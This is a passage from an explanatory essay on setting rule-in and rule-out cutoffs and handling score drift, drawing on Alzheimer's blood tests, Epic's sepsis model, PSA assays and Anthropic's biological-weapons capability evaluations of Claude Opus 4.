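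Better laboratory work can reduce that variation, but it can't remove the other cause, which is that people with and without amyloid often have similar p-tau levels. Hazan and colleagues note that this overlap is larger for even the best blood tests than for spinal fluid tests. A single cutoff, such as the one with the highest Youden's index, falls within the overlap and will misclassify some people with amyloid and some without it.

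### Setting two cutoffs

Researchers can set the two cutoffs in four steps:

1. Give the blood test and the reference test to the same group of people.
2. Choose a sensitivity, such as 95%, and find the score that 95% of the people with the condition reach or exceed. This is the rule-out cutoff.
3. Choose a specificity, such as 95%, and find the score that 95% of the people without the condition fall below. This is the rule-in cutoff.
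4. Count the people between the two cutoffs.

Each cutoff then has to meet only one requirement, and the price is the number of people in the fourth step.

The invented model test from earlier shows how quickly that drawback grows. Harmless models average 40 on it and dangerous ones 60, with a standard deviation of 10. A sensitivity of 95% requires a rule-out cutoff 1.64 standard deviations below the dangerous average, at about 44. A specificity of 95% requires a rule-in cutoff the same distance above the harmless average, at about 56. The table gives the results for 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous.

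| Sensitivity and specificity required | Rule-out cutoff | Rule-in cutoff | Wrong results | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 50 | 50 | 159 | 0 |
| 90% | 47 | 53 | 100 | 136 |
| 95% | 44 | 56 | 50 | 311 |
| 97.5% | 40 | 60 | 25 | 459 |

At 84%, the two cutoffs are the same and the test has no gray zone. Going from 84% to 90% leaves about two models undecided for every error it prevents, while going from 95% to 97.5% leaves about six. At 97.5%, nearly half of all models are in the gray zone.

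Real tests show a similar pattern. In one study of p-tau217 that Hazan and colleagues describe, 13.5% to 41% of participants fell in the gray zone, depending on how strict the requirements were. In another, which required 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, 13% to 23% did, depending on the group of patients. Only a more accurate test can shrink the gray zone without adding errors.

### The Lumipulse test

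The FDA cleared its first Alzheimer's blood test on May 16, 2025, according to its device database. Fujirebio's Lumipulse test divides the concentration of p-tau217 by that of β-amyloid 1-42, a form of amyloid whose level in the blood tends to fall as plaques build up. It is for people aged 50 or over who have symptoms of cognitive decline and are already seeing a specialist. A ratio of 0.00370 or less is negative, and 0.00738 or more is positive. The FDA calls anything in between "indeterminate" and advises doctors to consider further testing.

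Fujirebio set these cutoffs with 208 stored blood samples. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for Lumipulse doesn't give the required sensitivity and specificity in its account of the cutoffs, but it reports that 108 of the 114 samples from people with amyloid were above the lower cutoff, and 89 of the 94 from people without it were below the upper one. Both proportions are 94.7%, so Fujirebio was probably aiming for 95%.

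The main study then applied the cutoffs to 499 people with cognitive complaints or a diagnosis. All of them had a PET scan or a spinal fluid test regardless of their blood result, which avoids the verification bias that made PSA look better than it was in early studies.

| Blood test result | People | Had amyloid | Share with amyloid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 182 | 5 | 2.7% |
| Indeterminate | 98 | 49 | 50.0% |
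| Positive | 219 | 201 | 91.8% |

A positive result was therefore right about 92% of the time and a negative result about 97% of the time, while 19.6% of the patients got no clear answer. Amyloid was present in 50% of patients in the gray zone and 51% of everyone in the study. Doctors learned practically nothing from a gray-zone result, so "indeterminate" is a fair description of it.

Using either value as a single cutoff would have misclassified 72 people. The lower value would have produced 67 false positives and 5 false negatives, and the upper value 18 false positives and 54 false negatives. With both cutoffs, the test misclassified 23 people and left 98 unclassified.

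These results depend partly on the reference standard, which was a spinal fluid test also made by Fujirebio for 347 of the 499 people and a scan for the other 152. Among people with indeterminate blood results, 58% of those who had the spinal fluid test had amyloid, compared with 31% of those who had a scan. The scan group had only 29 indeterminate results and came from a different study, so the gap may have little to do with which reference test was used. But it is a reason not to assume that a scan and a spinal fluid test would give the same result in every uncertain case.

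The share of people in the gray zone also varied with who was tested. It was 16% among patients with mild cognitive impairment and 33% among the 49 people who reported cognitive decline but had no measurable impairment. In a separate group of 240 people with normal cognition, 32% fell in the gray zone and 18% tested positive.

A gray zone allows for patients whose true scores are close together, but it doesn't protect against drift in the measurements. In December 2025, Fujirebio told laboratories to stop using certain batches of its test. According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Lumipulse G pTau217/BAmyloid 142 Plasma Ratio* (2026), some ratios were falsely high, which moved patients from negative to indeterminate or positive even though the cutoffs hadn't changed. With three categories, a laboratory can track the share of patients in each and treat a sudden rise in indeterminate results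 as a warning, even before anyone knows which patients have amyloid.

### A test that only rules amyloid out

Roche (2025) announced in October that the FDA had cleared its p-tau181 test for primary care. Family doctors can use it to decide which patients aged 55 or over with new memory complaints probably don't need to see a specialist about Alzheimer's. In a study of 312 people, negative results were correct 97.9% of the time, but few of the participants had amyloid, which makes a high figure easier to reach.

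Only 22.4% of positive results were correct, according to Roche's guide for primary care doctors. The FDA says a positive result "may not be consistent with a positive amyloid PET scan result". The test has a rule-out cutoff but no rule-in cutoff, so in practice every patient who tests positive is in a gray zone. This many false alarms would be unacceptable if doctors started treatment based on a positive result, but here one leads to a referral and more tests, so an error does much less harm.

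The FDA advises against using the Roche test for patients already referred to a specialist, while Lumipulse is only for specialist care. The FDA approved each cutoff for a particular kind of patient at a particular stage, and the same cutoff could be a poor choice elsewhere.

### The same test in different clinics

Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In a memory clinic where half of 1,000 patients have amyloid, it gives 450 true positives and 50 false positives, so a positive result is right 90% of the time. If only 200 of the 1,000 have amyloid, as might happen in another setting, it gives 180 true positives and 80 false positives, so a positive result is right 69% of the time. Hazan and colleagues give the figures for three levels of prevalence.

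| Patients with amyloid | Positive results that are right | Negative results that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 97% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 97% | 69% |

The prevalence in the table can also stand for a doctor's estimate of the chance that one patient has Alzheimer's before the test. A negative result isn't enough to rule out the disease when the symptoms already point strongly to it, and a positive result isn't enough to diagnose it when they point elsewhere. Hazan and colleagues sensibly recommend a second test when the result and the clinical assessment disagree.

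Even with two cutoffs, the reliability of a positive result depends on how common amyloid is in the group being tested. In the Lumipulse study, a positive result was 10.7 times as common among people with amyloid as among people without it. If that ratio stayed the same in a group where 20% had amyloid, a positive result would be right about 73% of the time instead of 92%. Getting back to 92% would require a higher rule-in cutoff and probably a wider gray zone. The 73% estimate may itself be too high, since sensitivity and specificity can also change from one group of patients to another.

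Researchers can account for prevalence by requiring a minimum positive predictive value. For a diagnostic cutoff in Parkinson's disease, Zerenner and colleagues required both a positive predictive value and a specificity of at least 80%. Patients care more about the predictive value because they want to know whether their own result is right, but researchers must recalculate a cutoff chosen this way whenever prevalence changes.

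Such recalculations may become more common. The FDA (2026) cleared Roche's p-tau217 test on August 19, making it the fourth Alzheimer's blood test to reach the American market, according to the Alzheimer's Association (2026). Psychiatric News' *FDA Clears Two New Blood Tests to Detect Alzheimer's in Adults* (2026) reported that one of the two tests cleared that month is for adults as young as 40. Amyloid is much rarer at that age than among 80-year-olds at a memory clinic.

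### Does a gray zone only postpone the decision?

About one patient in five gets an inconclusive result from the Lumipulse test. The follow-up is a scan or a lumbar puncture. A scan exposes the patient to radiation and requires lying still for a long time. A lumbar puncture can cause headaches and is unsafe for people with certain bleeding disorders. Both need equipment and trained staff, which many health systems lack. In the United Kingdom, community memory clinics make most dementia diagnoses and seldom order either test, so they couldn't easily meet the demand a gray zone would create. Patients could wait a long time for a diagnosis or treatment.

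Hazan and colleagues are sceptical of the design for these reasons. They add that the second test may also fall near its own cutoff, leaving the patient no better informed. In one of their hypothetical cases, a 71-year-old woman who forgets names has a blood result in the gray zone, and a brain scan for shrinkage doesn't help. Her doctor still puts the chance of Alzheimer's pathology at about 50% and postpones the decision until another assessment in 6 to 12 months.

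A gray zone directs expensive tests to the patients who benefit most from them. In the Lumipulse data, scanning the 98 people with indeterminate results would prevent 49 errors compared with a single cutoff at either value, or one for every two scans. Scanning the other 401 people as well would correct the remaining 23 errors, or one for about every 17 scans. A clinic with a limited number of scans should therefore use them on people in the gray zone first.

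This argument depends on having a second test that is better than the first and available to the people who need it. Without one, the doctor still has to decide what to do about a result in the gray zone. Hazan and colleagues suggest that doctors could offer the new amyloid-lowering drugs only to patients with clearly positive results. That is a reasonable way to ration a treatment with risks, but it leaves the treatment decision with a single cutoff, the upper one. Doctors could also repeat the blood test later, though nobody yet knows how long they should wait.

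### What a developer would have to settle first

An AI developer could copy this design, and Anthropic has used a pair of cutoffs in its tests of AI models' biological weapons capabilities. Before testing starts, the developer needs to decide which further test will resolve a score in the gray zone. A second set of similar questions would probably repeat the first set's mistakes, the problem Pollanen warned about. An uplift trial would be better because it measures something closer to the real harm, but it is slow and its result may also be unclear.

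The rule-out cutoff is also harder to set for models than for patients, because developers have few if any models known to be dangerous. They can more easily find harmless models, such as old ones that have been public for years without contributing to a catastrophe. A developer could therefore estimate the specificity of its rule-in cutoff, but it would have to set the rule-out cutoff, which matters more for safety, largely by expert judgement.

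The developer must also decide how to handle the model during the second test. A patient can often wait six months because Alzheimer's develops over years, but a released model can cause harm on its first day. On the invented test with cutoffs of 44 and 56, the gray zone contains about 31 dangerous models and 280 harmless ones. If the developer puts stronger safeguards on all of them until the second test is finished, it restricts the 280 harmless models for that whole period. If it releases them with ordinary safeguards, the public can use the 31 dangerous models during that time, and the developer can't withdraw any whose weights it has published, even if the second test is positive.

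## A hospital sepsis score: what happens to a cutoff when scores shift

A cutoff that was a good choice when it was set can be a poor one a year later because the scores have shifted. The faulty Lumipulse batches caused this problem in a blood test. A larger case is the Epic Sepsis Model, software that hundreds of American hospitals use to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality, so hospitals have good reason to want an early warning. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the model calculates a risk score from the patient's record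 and alerts staff if the score reaches a cutoff the hospital has chosen. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic left each health system to decide how to balance false negatives against false positives.

### Two-thirds of cases missed

The University of Michigan's hospital used a cutoff of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended. Wong, Otles and colleagues checked the scores from 38,455 hospital stays there in 2018 and 2019 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%.

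| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model's sensitivity was therefore 33% and its specificity 83%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Positive results were right 12% of the time, and negative results were right 95% of the time. A patient who never reached the cutoff still had a 5.4% chance of sepsis, not far below the 6.6% for all patients. Doctors had also spotted many of the 843 cases themselves. Only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients the model flagged.

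Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low cutoff, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. The right cutoff does depend on who receives the alerts, but a higher one would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds missed at the researchers' cutoff. The choice of cutoff also doesn't affect the area under the ROC curve, which was only 0.63 in the study, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

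Part of that gap came from how Epic decided which patients had sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered an imprecise way to identify cases. The timing of the scores also mattered. A later study of 77,000 patients, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found that the model looked accurate mainly when the researchers included scores from after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, when their doctors already suspected it. The first version also used antibiotics as an input, so a high score could partly reflect a decision a doctor had already made.

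### More alerts from fewer patients

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, Michigan turned off the alerts because nurses said there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) then counted the alerts that a cutoff of 6 would produce across four health systems, counting at most one per patient per day.

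| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first and third rows, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of their healthier patients were gone, but that can explain only part of the rise in the share of patients with an alert. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the share would have risen only from 9% to 14%. The rest of the increase came from 410 additional alerts a day, presumably for patients who were sicker than usual.

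Wong, Cao and colleagues did not check how many of the alerts were correct. The model may have recognised very ill people quite accurately and still been a nuisance, because hospitals had built their sepsis procedures around bacterial infections and had few staff to spare. Nobody had changed the software or the cutoff, but the same cutoff now produced more alerts than hospitals could handle.

### A second version with local cutoffs

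Epic released a new version in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), Epic adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals can now train the model on their own past patients. By August 2025, Epic said 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the new version did better than the old one at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers found the cutoff at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each.

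| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Cutoff for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | Positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's cutoff of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. With Michigan's cutoff of 14, Emory would have had many more alerts. Each site had trained its own copy of the model, so a score of 20 might not mean the same thing at both. The patients also differed, and the model worked better at sites where more people arrived with sepsis than developed it in hospital.

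The results still depend on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues ran the new version on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham in Boston, without showing anyone the scores, and compared the scores with three official definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, 1.2%, 2.0% or 2.9% of visits involved sepsis, and the area under the curve was 0.94, 0.85 or 0.89. The researchers' version of Youden's method put the cutoff at 9 for the definition the hospital had used to train the model. At that cutoff, sensitivity was 82%, but only 11% of positive results were correct.

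### When the measuring scale changes

When scores drift, the remedy depends on what changed. The simplest case is a change in the measuring scale, where the same blood sample or patient now gets a different number.

This happened with prostate-specific antigen (PSA) tests. *Interassay Variability and Clinical Implications of Five Different Prostate-specific Antigen Assays* (Kaufmann, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2024) traces the cutoff of 4 ng/mL to a 1986 study by Hybritech, the first company to make a PSA test. Other companies' tests gave different readings for the same blood. In 1999 WHO introduced a common standard for calibrating them, which typically lowered readings by 20% to 25%. A reading of 4.0 on the old scale became about 3.1, so researchers recommended lowering the cutoff to 3.1.

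A laboratory can convert the cutoff to the new scale without finding out again which men had cancer. It measures the same stored samples on both scales and works out how to convert one reading into the other. Converting the cutoff in the same way leaves the same men positive, so sensitivity and specificity don't change. A laboratory that adopts the new scale but keeps the cutoff at 4 has in effect raised it to between 5.0 and 5.3 on the old scale.

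Kaufmann and colleagues compared five current tests on blood from 76 men. Their results give the following estimates for a man whose reading on the Roche test is 4.2.

| Test | Expected reading (ng/mL) | Manufacturer's cutoff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roche | 4.2 | 4 | Positive |
| Brahms | 4.7 | 4 | Positive |
| Diasorin | 3.9 | 3.2 | Positive |
| Abbott | 3.6 | 4 | Negative |
| Beckman | 3.4 | 3.1 | Positive |

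The lower cutoffs for Diasorin and Beckman make up for their lower readings, but Abbott's cutoff does not. If doctors ignored the manufacturers' cutoffs and used 4 for every test, three of the five results would be negative. *The evolving role of PSA in prostate cancer screening*, a review from January 2026, found that current screening trials use a cutoff of 3 without allowing for differences between tests.

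Even a careful conversion is only right on average. For most of the men, the Beckman reading was 10% to 32% below the Roche reading. PSA circulates in several forms, and the tests' antibodies don't detect all of them equally well. The tests therefore measure slightly different things, and no formula can correct for that in an individual patient.

### When the population changes

Sometimes the mix of patients changes while the scale stays the same. If sepsis becomes more common but patients with and without it score as before, a hospital can keep its old estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It only needs to put the new prevalence into the cost rule to find a new cutoff.

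Usually the patients within each group change as well. The first version of Epic's model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues tested the same cutoff of 6 in two county emergency departments and found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a specificity of 95.3%, compared with 33% and 83% at Michigan (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024). A hospital whose patients differ has to check the test again on them, which is why Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend local validation.

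### When the score's meaning changes

The same score can also come to indicate a different level of risk for the same sort of patient. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes how a model trained to predict COVID-19 deaths before there was a vaccine would greatly overestimate the risk of death once most people had been vaccinated. A patient in 2022 could have the same scan and score as a patient in 2020 but be much less likely to die.

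Converting the scores can't fix this, because the scores haven't changed. Old records don't help either, since they describe the link between score and death before vaccination. The hospital has to collect scores from new patients and wait to see who dies. Machine-learning researchers call a change in the link between score and outcome *concept shift*. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from covariate shift, roughly a change in the patients' characteristics, and prior shift, roughly a change in how common the outcome is.

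In real cases, the mix of patients and the meaning of a score often change together. COVID-19 changed who was in hospital, and it probably also changed what a high sepsis score meant, since fever and fast breathing were now more likely to come from a virus. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* examined a slower change by applying a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, the model missed one more case among the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the 89 without it. Those totals don't show how many of the additional errors came from changes in the mix of patients and how many from changes in medical practice.

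### A five-point rise in an AI test

These shifts can also happen with a dangerous-capability test. A developer changes the scale when it replaces the grader (the person or AI model that marks the answers) or improves its elicitation. The population changes when the developer tests a new kind of model, such as one that uses software tools to work through long tasks when earlier models only answered questions. The score's meaning changes with the threat, for instance when a commercial laboratory starts selling a service that performs what used to be the hardest step in making a weapon.

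If better elicitation lifts every score on the invented test by 5 points and the cutoff stays at 50, the average rises from 40 to 45 for harmless models and from 60 to 65 for dangerous ones. The sensitivity is then Φ(1.5), or 93%, and the specificity is Φ(0.5), or 69%. If scores instead fall by 5 points, perhaps because a new grader is stricter or the model refuses more of the questions, the sensitivity is 69% and the specificity is 93%.

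| Change in scores | Sensitivity | Specificity | Dangerous models missed (of 100) | Harmless models flagged (of 900) | Share of all models positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 84% | 16 | 143 | 23% |
| Up 5 points | 93% | 69% | 7 | 278 | 37% |
| Down 5 points | 69% | 93% | 31 | 60 | 13% |

A fall in scores is more dangerous than a rise and less likely to attract attention. Michigan's nurses noticed within weeks that they were getting too many alerts. But nobody has much reason to complain when a developer's test becomes too lenient, because the developer has less work and fewer delayed releases.

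Converting the cutoff to 55 after the rise, or to 45 after the fall, would restore the original 84% and 84%. When the grader changes, the developer can score a set of stored answers with both the old and new graders and compare the results, much as a laboratory does with stored blood. When elicitation changes, the developer has to rerun some older models. A single 5-point correction is also a simplification, because better tools may help a strong model much more than a weak one, and a model already near the top of the scale has little room to rise.

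Raising a cutoff after better elicitation is right if the developer set the cutoff by comparing models on this test and the new method only stretches the scale. But suppose the developer set the cutoff at 50 because human experts scored 50, and better prompting then lifts a model from 48 to 53. The experts' score hasn't changed, so the developer has learned that the model was more capable than it looked. If it raised the cutoff to 55, the model would fall below the cutoff despite outscoring the experts. The developer should keep the cutoff at 50 and retest the models it has already released, because their users can learn the better prompting too.

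A new kind of model may need new estimates of sensitivity and specificity as well as prevalence. A model trained heavily on exam questions could score 60 and be of little use to someone working in a laboratory, while one that scores 45 might make up for gaps in its knowledge by searching and checking its own work. The closest equivalent of local validation would be an uplift trial with at least one model of the new kind, because the old sensitivity and specificity wouldn't apply to models like these.

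A change in the threat can make the test miss many more dangerous models even if no scores change. Suppose that, with the new laboratory service available, every model scoring at least 45 is dangerous. About 135 of the 900 previously harmless models score between 45 and 50, so the test now misses about 151 dangerous models instead of 16, while the share of positive results stays at 23%. The developer could lower the cutoff to 45, but it could learn that 45 is the right number only from a new trial or a real incident.

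### Noticing the change

Hospitals can watch for many shifts without knowing who turned out to be ill. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) monitored patient data over a rolling 14-day window for harmful shifts, including those from COVID-19 and from changed laboratory tests. An AI developer could track its share of positive results, but the share alone can mislead because different causes can produce the same rise. In the invented example, the share rises from 23% to 37% when elicitation adds 5 points to scores. It would also reach 37% if the scale stayed the same and the proportion of dangerous models rose from 10% to 31%.

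The cutoff should rise to 55 if the scale has stretched, but fall to about 43 if more models are dangerous and the developer still treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. Rerunning a few old models under the new conditions would show which explanation is right, because their scores rise only if the scale has stretched. For a company that tests only a handful of models a year, this check is also more practical than looking for a trend in positive results, which would mean little with so few models.

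A developer has to look at attempted attacks, new commercial services and new uplift trials to notice a changed threat, because its test scores won't show the change. It can write down beforehand which of these would trigger a review. Hospitals have an easier time because they see outcomes every day. Dutta and colleagues could calculate the model's accuracy for each week of their five-and-a-half-month study, and they detected no drift.

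Outcomes can also mislead once people act on the scores. Wong, Currey and colleagues warn that an alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which the study's definition counts as signs of sepsis, making the alert look more accurate than it was. With AI models, the test would probably look less accurate than it was. If a positive result leads to strong safeguards that work, the model causes no harm and the result looks like a false positive. Mass General Brigham avoided the problem by hiding the scores from its staff during the study, but a developer can't release a possibly dangerous model with ordinary safeguards to check its test.

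## Anthropic's biological weapons tests: deciding inside the gray zone

In May 2025 Anthropic had to choose the safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, which includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 adds filters that block help with weapons, and much tighter security around the model's weights. A model reached the capability threshold for ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and use them. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 without concluding that the model had reached this threshold.

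### The tests and their cutoffs

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4, the report it published alongside the model, gives cutoffs for several biological tests. Some had both a rule-out and a rule-in cutoff, as the Lumipulse blood test does, and others had only one.

| Test | Cutoffs | Opus 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning to acquire a weapon (uplift trial) | 2.8 and 5 times | 2.53 times | Negative, but close |
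| Long virology task 1 | 50% and 80% | 83% | Positive |
| Long virology task 2 | 50% and 80% | 72% | Gray zone |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1% | Above 22.1% | Positive |
| Questions on biological weapons | 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | Negative |

Several of these results are weaker evidence than they look. The 83% on the first virology task was the best of five attempts. The cutoff for the image questions was the average score of human experts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already above it, and Anthropic had released that model under ASL-2 a few months earlier. Experts marked the answers to the weapons questions by hand, and Anthropic considered the scores unreliable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on those questions is 17 in its own system card and 18 in the one for Opus 4.

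The uplift trial matched the threshold's wording most closely because it measured what people could do with the model. Of seven leading developers, only Anthropic had run such a trial by July 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025).

### The weapons-planning trial

Anthropic recruited participants through two outside companies and put them in groups of 8 to 10. Each person had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

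The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, and the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%. Anthropic divided each model group's average by the control group's to get the uplift, which was 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure.

The cutoffs of 2.8 and 5 first appeared in Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 3.7. Before the trial reported there, the company had decided that an average score of 80% with the model would indicate ASL-3 capabilities and that a score below 50% would suggest several key steps were wrong. A "threat analysis" then suggested that an uplift of 5 times or more in a real-world trial would add significant risk, while 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable. Anthropic called written plans a much weaker stand-in for real attacks, which also require materials,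 practical skill and persistence, but it used similar cutoffs for the plans to be cautious.

The company said its best estimates of real-world uplift came from a probabilistic model, but it didn't publish the calculation behind the two cutoffs, so it's hard to judge how firm they are. If the analysis had put the lower cutoff at 2.5 instead of 2.8, Opus 4 would have been above it.

No model could have reached the upper cutoff of 5 times uplift, because with the control group at 25%, even a perfect score is an uplift of only 4 times. Anthropic also listed a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as a sign of significant risk. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to reach. If it means an average score of 80%, as in the earlier plan, a model could reach it with an uplift of 3.2 times.

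The scoring rubric had also changed. Sonnet 3.7's uplift was about 2.1 times in its own system card, but 1.53 times under Deloitte's updated rubric. If the update lowered Opus 4's uplift in the same proportion, the old rubric would have given about 3.5 times, well above the 2.8 cutoff. Converting the cutoff to the new scale, as with the PSA tests, wouldn't settle whether Opus 4 had passed it, because the 2.8 was meant for a real-world trial and nobody knows which rubric better matches the results of such a trial.

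### How precise is an uplift of 2.53?

With so few participants, a repeat of the trial could easily have given a different ratio. Anthropic reported averages of 25% ± 13% for the control group and 63% ± 13% for the Opus 4 group, but didn't define the ± in its account of the trial. It could be the standard deviation of individual scores or a 95% confidence interval for the average. It is unlikely to be the standard error of the average, because the standard deviation of individual scores would then be about 39 points. That is close to the maximum of 43 points for a group averaging 25%, which would require everyone to score either 0 or 100.

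Suppose first that 13 is the standard deviation and each group had nine people. The standard error of each average is 13/√9, or about 4.3 points, which is 17% of the control average and 7% of the Opus 4 average. The relative errors of a ratio combine roughly as

√(0.17² + 0.07²) ≈ 0.19.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction on a logarithmic scale. Dividing and multiplying 2.53 by e<sup>1.96 × 0.19</sup> (about 1.44) gives an interval of 1.8 to 3.6. If 13 is already the half-width of a 95% interval, the standard error is 6.6 points and the interval for the ratio is wider.

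| Meaning of the ± | Opus 4 uplift | Sonnet 4 uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of individual scores | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| 95% interval for the average | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |

Both intervals for Opus 4 include the cutoff of 2.8. The intervals are approximate. Fieller's method, which is more reliable when a ratio's denominator is uncertain, extends the wider one to 5.4, so that it crosses the upper cutoff too. Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group, because an error of a few points matters more when the average is 25% than when it is 63%. Adding people to the control group would have reduced the uncertainty more than adding people to the Opus 4 group.

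### The estimate or its upper limit?

Opus 4's measured uplift of 2.53 is below the cutoff of 2.8, so a developer that compares the measured uplift with the cutoff would count the result as negative. A developer that uses the upper end of the confidence interval instead could not, because the true uplift could plausibly be 3.6 or more.

Comparing the estimate with the cutoff is simpler, but it ignores that a trial of 18 people is less precise than one of 1,800. A model whose true uplift was exactly 2.8 would test negative about half the time. Comparing the upper limit makes such errors rare but produces more false positives. With nine people in each group, a model would have to score about 1.9 or less to test negative. Using the narrower interval, Anthropic would have needed about 117 people in each group to rule out danger at a measured uplift of 2.53. Comparing the upper limit also gives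 developers a good incentive to run larger trials, because doing so can get them a negative result.

The choice also implies a view about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If nothing else is known about the model, the narrower interval implies roughly a 30% chance that the true uplift is above 2.8. Comparing the estimate with 2.8 means acting when that chance exceeds 50%, which makes sense if the two errors are equally bad. If the upper limit is used instead, the threshold for acting falls to 2.5%, which makes sense if a miss is 39 times as bad. At 30%, stronger safeguards are worthwhile if a miss is more than about two and a half times as bad as a false alarm. Most people would accept that for biological weapons, provided 2.8 is roughly where the danger begins.

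### Safeguards without a verdict

Anthropic didn't report a confidence interval for the ratio, but it reasoned much as if it had used the upper limit of one. It said the result was too close to the cutoff to rule out that the model had reached the ASL-3 threshold. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that company policy required the stronger safeguards if a model had reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" one, so an uncertain result was enough to require them.

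Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company began work on the safeguards before it had a model that needed them, because it expected one soon. This preparation made the decision easier, because if Anthropic had started only after testing Opus 4, a false positive could have meant months of delay. Anthropic also treated the decision as reversible and said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

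The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI systems that check questions and answers in real time and block a narrow range of CBRN content. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions. It also added more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights.

Judging whether a model is "sufficiently far below" a threshold still takes a lot of discretion, as the Sonnet 4 decision shows. The model scored 55% and 63.5% on the two virology tasks, both in the gray zone, and its uplift interval includes 2.8 on the wider reading. Anthropic also noted that the trial had used an earlier, probably less capable version of the model. Anthropic still released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, partly because Deloitte's specialists found it similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4. Using this second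 kind of evidence was sensible, but an outsider could not have predicted the decision from the cutoffs.

### The "zone of ambiguity"

Further testing didn't settle the question. When Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of its policy in February, it said that capability levels set in advance were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biological tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity".

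Anthropic looked for a better test and supported a large laboratory trial. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

Anthropic could still protect its own models by treating uncertain results as positive, but it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. It conceded that "we can't rule it out" makes a weak case for action.

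### Claude Mythos 5 and two biological thresholds

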